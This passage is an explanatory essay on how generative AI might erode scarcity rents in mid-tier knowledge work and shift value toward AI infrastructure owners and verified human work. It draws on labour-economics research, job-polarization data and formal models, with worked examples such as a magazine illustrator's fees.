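# How AI could hollow out the middle of the labour market and concentrate rents at both ends

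## What the claim says and what it assumes

The barbell account is the prediction that wages and fees will shrink in mid-tier knowledge work once AI can do most routine cognitive and creative work cheaply. Mid-tier work here means the competent but standardized drafting, translation, illustration and analysis that supports much of the salaried middle class. The money would go instead to the two ends of the market, with the larger share going to the owners of AI infrastructure (the models, the data centres and the channels through which customers reach them) and the smaller share to people whose customers pay extra because a human did the work. Computers and offshoring had already reduced middle-wage employment before generative AI arrived, but mostly in other kinds of jobs.

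A hypothetical magazine illustrator charges $600 a picture but would accept as little as $250, which is what she could earn elsewhere in the same hours. The other $350 is a scarcity rent, the part of a price or wage that exists only because few people can supply the thing. If anybody could draw as well as she does, rivals would bid the fee down to $250.

Each of the illustrator's pictures is worth $900 to the magazine, which pays her $600 and so comes out $300 ahead. If the art director uses an image model instead, the marginal cost (the cost of producing one more picture) is a few cents of computing plus perhaps $60 of the art director's time spent writing prompts and discarding failures. The AI picture is worse and worth only $500 to the magazine, but it leaves the magazine about $440 ahead. It is a good-enough substitute, meaning one that is inferior but adequate for the buyer's purpose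 at its price. To keep the commission, the illustrator has to cut her fee to $460, which would also leave the magazine $440 ahead.

The illustrator still has her job, but she has lost $140 of rent on every picture, which a count of employed illustrators would not show. The magazine keeps that $140, and the AI company gains none of it because the magazine still buys the human picture. Economists use the term "value capture" for who keeps the money a product brings in, as distinct from who made the product or how many people worked on it. The illustrator would leave the trade only if her fee fell below what she can earn elsewhere. That would happen if the model improved until its pictures were worth $750 to the magazine, because the most she could charge and still get the commission would then be $210.

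Someone forecasting her troubles would probably start with AI exposure, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. Rough sketches, colour variants and finished renderings would count towards the score, but arguing with an editor about what the article means probably wouldn't. A high score doesn't show whether the magazine will use the model, or what happens to the $600 if it does.

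### The curve

The account comes from a May 2026 position paper, *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, by two Cambridge researchers, one in land economy and one in computer science (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026). They mainly want governments to treat the certification of human work as a labour-market institution rather than a luxury label. They use the barbell, in which AI hollows out the middle of the labour market and concentrates rents at both ends, to explain why this matters so much, but add that a reader can accept the recommendation and reject the barbell.

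The claim takes the form of a curve with two peaks. The tall left peak stands for the rents of whoever controls AI infrastructure, and it grows as AI spreads. The trough stands for standardized knowledge work that has lost its scarcity. The right peak is lower and narrower, and stands for work that buyers value because they can verify that a human did it. This work is well paid per unit but has room for few workers. The curve falls away at both outer edges. On the far left are firms that build applications on someone else's model and own no bottleneck. On the far right is the great deal of human work that nobody verifies or pays extra for.

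The height of the curve represents economic value, not the number of people employed, so the trough can be deep even if employment stays high. The claim is that the workers who remain "need not be fewer in aggregate terms, but they are ...", and that scarcity sustains pay and status. Job counts alone therefore can't settle whether the claim is right.

The horizontal axis arranges people and firms by what protects their income once AI output is abundant. McGurk and Khachaturov say this is a latent ordering, which nobody measures directly. The axis has no units, and where a tax accountant or a hospital nurse belongs on it is a matter of judgement, so nobody can plot wage data along it and look for the dip. The curve illustrates the hypothesis, which can be tested only through the separate claims behind it.

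They also call the barbell a conditional prediction, because strikes and other collective action, antitrust cases, publicly owned AI infrastructure or stronger labour law could change the outcome. As an example, they cite a recent Chinese court ruling that restricts firms from laying off workers on AI grounds. They concede that the most relevant precedent goes against them. In many trades, factory goods undercut handicraft, lowered hand workers' earnings and eventually displaced much of the sector, and skilled artisans did not generally become a premium class. But they argue that AI also competes in markets where authorship is part of what the customer buys, so abundant machine output makes human authorship scarcer and more prized. This is a reason to expect some premium, though they acknowledge that it doesn't show how many people could live on it.

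Within the trough, they expect the pressure to vary. It should be strongest where output is standardized, buyers can easily check quality and will accept "good enough", and human origin isn't part of the product. Magazine illustration fits this description fairly well, since an art director can judge a picture at a glance. A structural engineer's calculations fit it badly because errors are costly and regulation may require a human to take responsibility for them.

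### Five premises

The account needs all five of the following.

1. AI supplies adequate standardized output at low marginal cost. Training a model is expensive, but the developer pays for it once, and each further output costs little. Books and software already had cheap copies; with generative AI a new picture costs almost as little as a copy of an old one. McGurk and Khachaturov extend the point to AI agents, which can take on strings of coordinating work such as scheduling, routing and dealing with customers.

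2. This removes the scarcity rent of the people who used to make such output, including those who keep their jobs. The obvious objection is that AI makes these same people more productive, and experiments on writing and customer support have found that it does. McGurk and Khachaturov accept the finding and deny that it protects anyone's pay. A worker can produce more and still be easier to replace, if AI lets many others produce something similar.

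3. Owners of AI infrastructure keep much of the value released. The illustrator's $140 went to a magazine. If several companies sell similar models, competition should push their prices down towards marginal cost and leave most of the gain with buyers. The premise therefore needs a bottleneck that rivals can't easily get around, such as control of computing capacity or of access to customers.

4. Buyers pay more for verified human work, and the workers keep the premium. These can come apart. A platform that runs the verification and controls access to buyers might take the extra money for itself, a danger McGurk and Khachaturov discuss at some length. They also observe that women, migrants and low-paid workers do much of the care work that ought to qualify, and that these workers are often badly placed to collect.

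5. Nothing else restores a comparable number of well-paid middling jobs. Earlier technologies destroyed some occupations and created others. Here McGurk and Khachaturov lean on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that automation lowers the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, when it replaces workers without creating new tasks for them. McGurk and Khachaturov write "if this applies to generative AI", and a lot hangs on the "if".

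If infrastructure owners can't keep the gains, mid-tier workers still lose, but the gains go to consumers as lower prices and to ordinary firms as higher profits, and there is no left peak. If buyers won't pay more for a thing because of who made it, or if a platform keeps the extra money, there is no right peak. If many new mid-tier jobs appear, the trough lasts only a decade or two. And if mid-tier workers stay scarce, no trough forms.

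The two peaks also depend on each other. A falling labour share leaves ordinary households with less to spend on human-made goods and services. McGurk and Khachaturov conclude that demand for human work will come mainly from rich buyers, who use it as a mark of status, and from institutions that need a person to answer for a decision. The rich buyers get much of their money from the AI-driven gains at the other peak. So the more the middle loses out, the more the human premium depends on spending by the people who gain from AI.

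### How McGurk and Khachaturov rate their own evidence

An appendix to the paper grades its core claims. One concerns Veblen goods, which people want more of as the price rises, because a high price signals status.

| Claim | Evidence they cite | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI lowers the cost of standardized cognitive work | Productivity studies of particular tasks; theory of information goods | Supported as mechanism |
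| Mid-tier work loses its scarcity premium | Exposure studies; research on earlier job polarization; automation theory | Plausible but not directly demonstrated |
| Labels of human origin raise what buyers will pay | Studies of handmade goods, provenance and AI art | Supported in bounded domains |
| Human work becomes Veblen-like | No direct systematic evidence; theories of status and signalling | Forward-looking prediction |
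| Verification systems affect workers' bargaining power | Economics of certification; AI rules; the Hollywood writers' contract | Normative and under-tested |

This is unusually candid for a position paper. The whole account depends on the second row, and the verdict on it looks right. Exposure studies estimate what AI could do, polarization research describes the effects of earlier technologies, and automation theory predicts what would happen under given assumptions. None of this is direct evidence that AI has lowered an illustrator's or an analyst's pay.

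The table also has no row for the claim that infrastructure owners will keep the gains, although this is the taller of the two peaks, or for the claim that no other source of good jobs in the middle will appear. McGurk and Khachaturov argue that gains will concentrate at the top by drawing on literature about platform capitalism, which describes how owners of digital marketplaces extract rents. Their table does not grade the separate question of whether sellers of AI models are in the same position.

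### How far the United States is from saturation

The prediction concerns markets in a state of AI saturation, where AI output is abundant, cheap and adequate across most cognitive and creative work. Usage figures suggest the United States hasn't reached that state. A Census Bureau survey found that 25.0% of establishments had used AI in the previous two weeks and 28.2% expected to use it within six months, according to a December Goldman Sachs note cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

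Adoption has grown, but by less than the raw series suggests. Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment* that the survey's first reading, in September 2023, was 3.7%, and that the figure had reached about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about use "in any business function", and measured adoption jumped to about 18%. About eight of the points between 3.7% and 25% therefore came with a change of wording.

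Use also varies widely by industry and firm size. Lichtenberg puts the rate above 60% for computing and publishing firms, so the illustrator's customers are among the heaviest users. In the spring, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the rate at 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and around 14% in retail.

Surveys of workers give higher numbers than surveys of firms. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that 16% used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). A year earlier, the figures were 45% and 10% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Part of the gap between the two kinds of survey arises because a plain count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census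 Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Some employees also use AI where their firm has not formally adopted it.

How much workers use AI matters more to the barbell account than how many have tried a chatbot, and they use it for only a small share of their work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, but that it assisted only 6.3%, and saved 2.2%, of all work hours. The savings are workers' own estimates.

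Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who also ran that survey, asked workers about the specific tasks in their jobs. Their paper, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". Four in five detailed occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but no detailed task has an adoption rate above 70% among the people who do it. Several well-known exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in actual use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure predicts, perhaps because of modest technical skills or rules about private data. This weakens the case for inferring present damage to the middle from exposure alone, since clerical work is among the main kinds of work the account expects to lose value.

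AI assists about one work hour in sixteen, so wage and job figures up to late 2026 cover only an early stage, and stable national averages can't rule out a trough later. Low overall use is also weak evidence that any particular market is safe. A handful of agencies with image models could supply pictures that once took hundreds of illustrators, even while most firms in the economy reported no AI use. And the illustrator's fee fell by $140 because her client had a credible alternative, even though the client bought no AI picture.

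## Four meanings of the middle, and the earlier loss of middle-wage jobs

McGurk and Khachaturov write that AI hollows out the middle, but they use "the middle" in four senses. Their abstract refers to the middle of the skill distribution. A later passage concerns "the median knowledge worker", who earns more than most people do. Their evidence from a customer-support experiment concerns the extra pay that experience brings within one job, and their forecast for consumers concerns mass-market goods. A loss in one sense need not mean a loss in the others, so each needs its own name.

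The wage middle is the set of occupations whose average pay is close to the median for all jobs. Labour economists nearly always mean this one when they refer to the middle. The performance middle consists of people who are neither very good nor very bad at a particular job. The career middle is the stage between trainee and senior. The product middle is the range of goods that are better than the cheapest on offer but well short of the best.

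Three invented workers occupy different positions on these scales.

| Worker | Wage middle | Performance middle | Career middle | Product middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal, eight years in, average at the job | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside: her work goes into expensive legal advice |
| Junior programmer, first year, average for a beginner | Above | Below, for now | Below | Inside: ordinary business software |
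| Senior translator, among the best in her line | Inside | Above | Above | Inside: manuals and brochures |

If law firms stop hiring paralegals, jobs disappear from the middle of the wage distribution. Junior programming jobs are in the upper part of the wage distribution but at the bottom of the career ladder. If software companies stop filling them, the number of mid-career programmers would start to fall only several years later, when the people who weren't hired would have reached that stage.

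AI might also bring weak programmers up to the average, which would crowd the middle of the performance distribution, so "hollowing out" describes this process poorly. McGurk and Khachaturov's argument about scarcity depends on this crowding, since average work loses its rent when many more people can produce it.

The translator's case shows how badly pay statistics can mislead. Suppose ten people translate between two languages. Seven, including the senior translator, work on manuals and brochures for $50,000 a year, and three work on contracts for $80,000, so average pay is $59,000. Machine translation then takes over the manuals and brochures, and the seven leave for jobs that pay $40,000. People no longer do any of the work in the product middle, and the seven each earn $10,000 a year less, but average pay among translators has risen to $80,000.

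The middle can hollow out even within a single skill. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models a school that chooses what to teach without foreseeing how AI will change wages. In one extension, motivated by the example of coding, AI lowers the value of intermediate proficiency while basic and advanced training still pay off. The school steers students toward that intermediate level, where AI competes with them most directly. Peterson derives this result from assumptions rather than wage data, but it is a coherent possibility and could happen entirely within well-paid occupations.

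### Routine tasks and the computer

The wage middle has the longest statistical record of the four, and the standard explanation of its decline is routine-biased technological change. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) introduced the idea by classifying tasks, whereas earlier economists had mostly classified workers by education. The paper defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and much of bookkeeping are routine. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque were nonroutine by this definition, although most adults find both easy.

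Their model of the economy is one equation:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ Nᵝ

Output Q depends on routine labour R, computer capital C and nonroutine labour N. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of nonroutine work. R and C appear as a sum because a clerk and a computer are interchangeable in routine tasks. The model then works through the effects of cheaper computing:

1. No employer pays a clerk more for a unit of routine work than a computer would cost, so the routine wage falls with the price of computing.
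2. Firms buy more computers, and the total amount of routine work they get done goes up.
3. Nonroutine work becomes more productive, because it has more routine output to draw on. A lawyer who can search all the relevant case law gets more out of an hour's thought.
4. Workers who are reasonably good at nonroutine tasks switch to them, and the others stay and accept the lower wage.

If β is one half, halving the price of computing halves the routine wage and doubles the nonroutine wage.

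To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined task descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government catalogue of jobs, with census and survey data on who held those jobs between 1960 and 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, while nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew. The shift was negligible in the 1960s, accelerated in each later decade, and was concentrated in industries that were computerizing fast. When the task shifts are translated into demand for education, the model explains 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect comes from task changes within occupations that kept the same name, which a count of jobs by title would miss.

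The account so far implies gains for educated workers but not a hollow middle. Polarization follows only if routine jobs are in the middle of the pay scale, as those of office clerks, machine operators and craft workers largely were, and if something holds up employment at the bottom. Autor and colleagues reasoned that computers do little to replace nonroutine manual work or to help with it. Autor and the economist David Dorn took up that point in a 2013 study of US local labour markets between 1980 and 2005. Places that had specialized in routine work adopted more information technology, and more of their less-educated workers moved into low-paid service jobs.

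Europe showed a similar pattern. In *Explaining Job Polarization* (2011), Goos, Manning and Salomons ranked 21 occupations by pay and split them into four low-paid, nine middling and eight high-paid. Between 1993 and 2006, the low-paid group's share of hours worked rose relative to the middling group's in all 16 Western European countries studied, and the high-paid group's share did so in all but Portugal. Because 1993 was a recession year and 2006 a boom year, they also plotted the years in between, and found mainly a trend and little sign of the business cycle. Routinization explained more of the polarization than offshoring did. In the published article, *Explaining job polarization* (2014), they extended the data to 2010 and concluded that the two together account for much of the polarization.

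Most of the share that middle-paid jobs lost went to high-paid jobs. According to the OECD's *What is happening to middle-skill workers?*, the share of middle-paid jobs in its member countries fell by more than 11 percentage points between the mid-1990s and 2016–18. The share of high-paid jobs rose by 9 points, which leaves about 2 for low-paid jobs. Some researchers doubt that low-paid jobs grew enough to justify the word "polarization". The sociologists Oesch and Piccitto, who studied Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK from 1992 to 2015, call the case for polarization in Western Europe weak.

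### A barbell with different ends

The lower end of the old pattern consisted of cleaners, home carers, kitchen staff and security guards. Employers kept hiring them because machines couldn't do the work, but so many people could do it that their pay contained little or no scarcity rent. In the AI barbell, by contrast, somebody collects a rent at both peaks. Home care jobs multiplied in the earlier period, but a home carer on the minimum wage belongs on the low right-hand edge of McGurk and Khachaturov's curve, with the human work that nobody pays extra for.

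McGurk and Khachaturov describe the AI era as an "intensification" of the polarization already seen in job and wage data. This overstates the continuity, because the earlier studies counted jobs or hours at different levels of pay, whereas the barbell concerns rents. McGurk and Khachaturov also say that generative AI competes within the high-skill tier rather than below it. If AI mainly lowers high wages, they move towards the median, and more workers earn middle wages.

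The older research is more useful for its mechanism. Once a machine can do a task, pay for that task falls towards the machine's cost. In 2003 the need for explicit rules limited which tasks computers could do, and Autor and colleagues noted that very few computer technologies could "solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments". Language models now do both, and they learn from examples without anybody writing out the rules. A bookkeeper in 1990 could avoid competing with computers by moving into work that involved judgement and persuasion, if she was good at it, but a paralegal today can't rely on that option.

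### Change before generative AI

In the United States, employment had stopped polarizing several years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, found strong growth at both ends of the pay scale between 2000 and 2010 and a much weaker version of the same pattern up to 2016. From 2016 to 2022, the low-paid and middle-paid shares of employment each fell by about 2 percentage points and the high-paid share rose by slightly more than 4. Low-paid service jobs, which had sustained employment at the bottom of the pay scale, stopped growing in the early 2010s. Deming and colleagues attribute this mainly to a tighter labour market that made these workers more expensive.

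Deming and colleagues call the new pattern skill upgrading. Secretarial and back-office jobs have lost more than half their share of US employment since 1990, while management and business analysis have grown. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024, with computer occupations accounting for about 60% of the increase. Junior programmers were therefore entering one of the country's fastest-growing occupations. Retail sales jobs fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, and Deming and colleagues suspect that AI contributed to the decline. Companies have used predictive AI since at least the mid-2010s, and online retailers, which adopted it early, use it to set prices and manage stock.

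They also measured "churn" over a longer period. They added up the changes in each occupational group's share of employment over a decade, counting rises and falls alike. For example, sales work fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points. On this measure, 1940 to 1970 was the most disruptive period since 1880, and 1990 to 2017 was the calmest. Farming took ninety years to shrink from more than 40% of employment to about 3%.

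These findings weaken any argument that AI will continue an existing US trend towards polarization. They are less helpful on pay, because churn counts people by occupation and doesn't change when an illustrator keeps working for a lower fee. The data also end too early to show much effect of generative AI, and Deming and colleagues can't yet separate a lasting change after 2019 from the aftermath of the pandemic.

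Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer make a different objection in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024). They argue that technology had little to do with the slow wage growth of recent decades. They blame policy choices that gave employers too much power over typical workers, and point to the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. Their argument is compatible with the finding by Goos and colleagues that changes in wage-setting institutions explained little of Europe's job polarization, because Bivens and Zipperer are explaining how much jobs pay, while Goos and colleagues are explaining which jobs exist. For example, weak unions can explain why clerks' pay stagnated without explaining why there are so few clerks.

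Technology and bargaining power both affect the magazine illustrator's fee. Before image models, any fee between $250 and $900 would have left both her and the magazine better off, and they settled on $600. The model lowers the top of that range to $460. A strong guild might have got her $850 before, but now it couldn't get her more than $460 unless it could also stop the magazine from using the model. Bivens and Zipperer are right that power affects how much of the available money a worker gets, but in this example the technology has also reduced how much is available.

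### When machines start in the middle

Routine-biased change explains the survival of low-paid work by what machines can't do. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, add a second reason, which is that low-paid people are cheap. Their model arranges tasks from least to most complex and workers from least to most skilled, and competition assigns each task to whichever worker or machine does it at the lowest cost. Automation is "interior" when machines take a band of tasks in between and leave people with both the simplest and the most complex ones. At the bottom this requires:

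least skilled worker's wage ÷ worker's output < machine's cost ÷ machine's output

Suppose a hotel cleaner earns $15 an hour and cleans three rooms in that time, or $5 a room. A robot costs $12 an hour and cleans two, or $6 a room, so the cleaner keeps the work. If the minimum wage rises to $20, the cleaner costs $6.67 a room and the hotel buys the robot. Acemoglu and Loebbing prove that a minimum wage can, under certain conditions, move automation from the middle of the skill range to the bottom. The most skilled workers, too, keep their work only if they cost less than a machine for the same output.

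Because the model determines wages, the underlying condition concerns relative productivity. Among the simplest tasks, the least skilled workers' advantage over machines must grow as tasks get simpler, and among the most complex tasks, the most skilled workers' advantage must grow as tasks get more complex. If both hold and machines are cheap enough to be worth using, automation begins in the middle of the complexity range. If either fails, automation never begins there. When it does begin in the middle, wages fall most, relative to everyone else's, for workers whose skills are closest to the automated tasks, which polarizes both jobs and pay.

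As machines get cheaper, the band of tasks they do widens and can spread beyond the middle. It can spread down until machines do all the simple tasks, and then the least skilled workers lose the most. It can also spread to the top, if machines are relatively better at complex tasks than even the most skilled workers are. The second case deserves attention because language models are much better at drafting a contract than at cleaning a hotel room.

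In Acemoglu and Loebbing's own simulation, by contrast, AI harms low-skill workers most, rather than those in the middle. They fit the model to US wages and to the estimated effects of automation between 1980 and 2016–17, then represent AI as an improvement in machines' ability to do tasks they had not previously taken over. Inequality rises by more than it would in a repeat of the 1980–2016 wave, and the highest-skilled workers still gain. But the simulation is weak evidence about whom generative AI will hurt, because it takes its pattern of what machines are good at from an era of industrial robots and office software.

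The model can't produce the barbell's left peak either. Its markets are competitive and machines sell for what they cost to make, so nobody earns a rent by owning them. Under these assumptions, average wages always rise after automation, and the worst losses for particular groups come early, before productivity gains have built up. Acemoglu and Loebbing note that the effects on wages would be worse if markets weren't competitive, which is the situation the barbell account predicts.

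### Hand workers and the factory

Few artisans became a premium class during industrialisation, and this precedent is a problem for the right peak. McGurk and Khachaturov reply that AI also competes where authorship matters. Their reply depends on a distinction between a "functional economy", where buyers care about what a thing does, and a "symbolic economy", where they care about what it means and who made it.

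Machines entered the symbolic economy long ago, however. The Jacquard loom of 1801, which Autor and colleagues call arguably the first digital computer, wove inlaid patterns by following instructions punched onto cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a portrait of Jacquard in black and white silk. People buy a woven portrait for its meaning, but that meaning doesn't protect the weaver if buyers get the same meaning from a machine-made version. Weavers would have been protected only if customers had cared that a person, or a particular weaver, had made the cloth.

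Much mid-tier knowledge work fails this stricter test. A law firm's client seldom knows which paralegal summarized the documents, and users of business software rarely know who programmed it. Translators of dishwasher manuals aren't credited, though literary translators may be. Magazine illustration is a better case for McGurk and Khachaturov, because illustrators often sign their pictures. Some of the $400 difference in value to the magazine between the illustrator's picture and the model's may come from her name.

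They could reply that people began to care about hand weaving only once it became rare. Handmade goods do carry a premium today, but they became rare because most hand production collapsed, and the potters and tailors who now earn the premium are not the people who lost their livelihoods to the factory. If a premium for human translation took a generation to appear, it would not help a translator who has to pay her rent this year.

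The precedent better supports the trough. In the history that McGurk and Khachaturov take from the economist Robert Allen, hand workers' earnings fell before much of their sector disappeared, so for a time many still had their trade but earned less from it.

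## How cheap, adequate output removes the market for mid-quality work

Factories undercut hand weavers because each extra yard of machine-made cloth took so little labour. The first premise of the barbell account is that each extra draft, translation or picture made with AI also takes little labour, and that buyers find the results adequate. Whether this empties the middle of a market depends on the prices of AI and human work at each level of quality, and on the highest quality AI can reach.

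### The price that human work has to meet

An AI developer pays only once for the chips, electricity, data and researchers' salaries that go into training a model, so the price it needs to break even falls sharply as it sells more. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and 5 cents on running the model for each picture. It must charge $10.05 per picture if it sells 100 million, but only 15 cents if it sells 10 billion. An illustrator gets no such saving, because her hundredth picture takes about as many hours as her first.

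Once the developer has spent the billion, it gains from any sale above 5 cents. Competition between similar models can therefore push the price far below what would repay the training. For the magazine illustrator it hardly matters whether this happens, since even $10 is little compared with the time an art director spends on prompts and rejects. The most she can charge and still keep the commission is:

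highest fee for human work = full cost of using AI + extra value of the human version

With the earlier figures, the maximum fee is $60 + ($900 − $500) = $460. Nearly all of the $60 pays for the art director's time, so free computing would lower the maximum fee by only a few cents. If the art director needed twice as long to get a usable picture, the maximum fee would rise to $520.

The conditions McGurk and Khachaturov give for strong substitution all affect this calculation. Standardized work leaves little room for a person to add value. One dishwasher manual is much like another, so a senior translator's version is worth only slightly more than a machine's. When AI output is cheap to check, the full cost of using it stays low. Tolerant buyers see little extra value in better work, and buyers who don't care who or what made the work see none in the illustrator's signature.

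Clients have more reason to pay for human work when mistakes are expensive. If an AI draft of a contract has a 3% chance of containing a mistake that costs the client $50,000, and a lawyer's draft has a 1% chance, the AI draft carries an extra expected cost of $1,000, which could easily exceed the saving on the lawyer's fee. A legal requirement for an engineer's signature also reduces the gain from using AI, because the client still pays the engineer to check the work and saves only on the drafting.

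McGurk and Khachaturov also expect less substitution where expert knowledge is difficult to evaluate. This is right if buyers know when they can't judge the work. A company that knows it can't judge a market analysis may have to pay an analyst to check the AI's version, so it might as well hire the analyst to write it. But a buyer who doesn't realise they can't tell good work from bad may choose the cheaper version, and then the difficulty of evaluation speeds up substitution.

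### A gap above the quality ceiling

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, built a formal model of a market for creative work in which mid-quality products disappear, leaving cheap AI products and excellent human ones. Like McGurk and Khachaturov, they call the outcome a barbell, but the two barbells have different ends.

The result comes from the shapes of two cost curves. A person's cost is γq²/2, where q is quality and γ sets how expensive human effort is. Doubling the quality therefore quadruples the cost, which Zhang and Zhang attribute to mental fatigue. The cost of using AI is cq + κ, where κ is a small set-up cost for tasks such as writing prompts, and c is so low that the line is almost flat. The line stops at the quality ceiling, the highest quality AI can supply in that market at that time. Only people can supply higher quality, so the lowest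 available cost jumps at the ceiling, and this jump is the "non-convex" part of the title.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Extra quality costs AI users almost nothing, so all of them produce at the ceiling.
2. They all earn the same from it, because their own skill no longer affects the product.
3. People who work without AI earn more the more skilled they are.
4. The least skilled creators leave the market, the next group uses AI, and only those above some level of skill go on working by hand.
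5. Work slightly better than AI's costs a person far more to make and sells for only slightly more. Even the least skilled of those still working by hand must therefore be well above the ceiling, and nobody supplies the qualities in between.

The weak point is the claim that anyone will be above the cutoff. The proof assumes that prices rise ever more steeply with quality and that skill can increase without limit, so at some level of skill, working by hand pays better than using AI. But real skill has a limit, and if the ceiling on AI quality is high enough, even the best person in the trade falls below the cutoff.

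### An illustration with invented numbers

The following simplified version of the model illustrates how the gap opens and does not estimate any real market. Each buyer has a taste for quality, t, between 0 and 1, and values work of quality q at t × q. Human work is available at every quality up to 1, and competition among its makers holds the price at its cost, q²/2.

Without AI, a buyer keeps paying for better work until more quality would cost more than it is worth to him, which happens when quality q equals his taste t. A buyer with a taste of 0.7 buys quality 0.7, and his gain (value minus price) is t²/2, or 0.245. Tastes cover the whole range, so the qualities sold do too.

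AI now offers quality 0.5 at a price of 0.045, when human work of that quality costs 0.125. A buyer switches if

0.5t − 0.045 > t²/2

which is true for every taste between 0.1 and 0.9. The buyer at 0.7 loses 0.14 in value by accepting worse work but saves 0.2 on the price. Nothing between quality 0.5 and quality 0.9 finds a buyer any more.

| Buyer's taste | Gain from the best-suited human work | Gain from AI of quality 0.5 at 0.045 | Gain from AI of quality 0.6 at 0.05 |
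|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.130 |
| 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.305 | 0.370 |
| 0.95 | 0.451 | 0.430 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.550 |

People with tastes below 0.1 still buy some very crude human work, but only because the example assumes that a person can produce it for almost nothing.

A worker who produces work of quality 0.7 can't stay in business by cutting her fee. By the earlier formula, her usual customer would pay at most 0.045 + 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.185, which is less than her costs of 0.245.

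The best workers keep their customers but have less room to bargain over price. Suppose the most demanding buyer has only one possible supplier, a worker whose work is of quality 1 and costs her 0.5 to produce. She could charge up to 1, for a scarcity rent of up to 0.5. Once the buyer can use AI instead, she can charge at most 0.545, which limits her rent to 0.045. This loss doesn't appear in the gap in the market, because her work is still on sale.

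Now suppose the ceiling on AI quality rises to 0.6, at a price of 0.05. The most demanding buyer gains 0.55 from AI and only 0.5 from the best human work, so he switches too, and the top end of the market for human work disappears. He switches even though AI is still 40% short of the best human quality, because the best human work is so expensive to make. He would prefer any AI product whose quality exceeds its price by more than 0.5.

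The threshold of about one half comes from the cost curve chosen for the example. If the finest human work cost 0.25 instead, AI would have to reach a quality of a little over 0.75. In either case, humans who hold the top of the market through quality alone keep it only while the best quality AI can reach stays below the threshold. A buyer who valued human origin itself at more than 0.05 would stay with the human, but for a reason other than quality.

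### What the simulations can support

Zhang and Zhang also ran numerical versions of their model, and the first shows a much smaller effect than their summary of it suggests. Before AI, 14.4% of consumers buy human work at a price of 2.32. Afterwards, 12.8% buy it at 2.00, and another 35.4% buy AI work at 1.10. Nearly all the AI sales therefore go to people who previously bought nothing. Human creators lose about a ninth of their sales and 23% of their revenue, which is a real loss but hardly the disappearance of a middle class. The calculation also assumes a single level of quality for human work, so it does not model a middle tier.

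Zhang and Zhang report that the average price falls by 72.3%, but their prices and market shares imply a fall of about 42%. They also describe the AI price of 1.10 as close to marginal cost, although they set marginal cost at 0.05. That markup leaves a large profit, and they give no good reason why competition wouldn't remove it.

Their second simulation follows 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers over 200 periods. The creators learn by trial and error whether to stay as they are, retrain, adopt AI or leave. The number still working falls almost to zero between periods 40 and 60, then partly recovers. About 18% of the original creators survive, having moved from technical skill towards creative skill.

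That is nine people, and their survival isn't a finding, because Zhang and Zhang deliberately tuned the parameters so that some humans, but not all, would survive. Their automated search rewarded human survival and penalized early extinction. They also set the AI quality ceiling at 65% of human quality and made AI's technical ability improve several times faster than its creative ability, which largely determines in advance who survives. The run passed four of six validation checks, according to a label on their chart. The simulation shows that a collapse followed by a small recovery is possible under some assumptions, but it contains no sales data, so it can't stand in for measured effects in real markets.

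Other models drop the assumption that protects the human end of the market. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, a 2026 model of creators who choose whether to use AI, sets the quality of human work at 1 and lets AI quality be higher or lower, at a fraction of the human cost. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), which studies how a platform should pay creators, no creator strictly prefers working by hand in equilibrium, though some may be indifferent.

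*GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) treats AI's marginal cost as negligible compared with human effort, but makes AI's productivity depend on human-made work. If that dependence holds, driving people out of a market could eventually limit how productive AI can become there. Human creators therefore have some value to AI producers, though that doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay them for it.

### When a flood of content makes good work harder to find

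Cheap output takes up buyers' attention as well as their money. An art director looking for an illustrator has to get through more portfolios if most of them are machine-made, and Zhang and Zhang call this "information pollution". They subtract a search cost from every buyer's gain:

search cost = β ln(1 + ηD)

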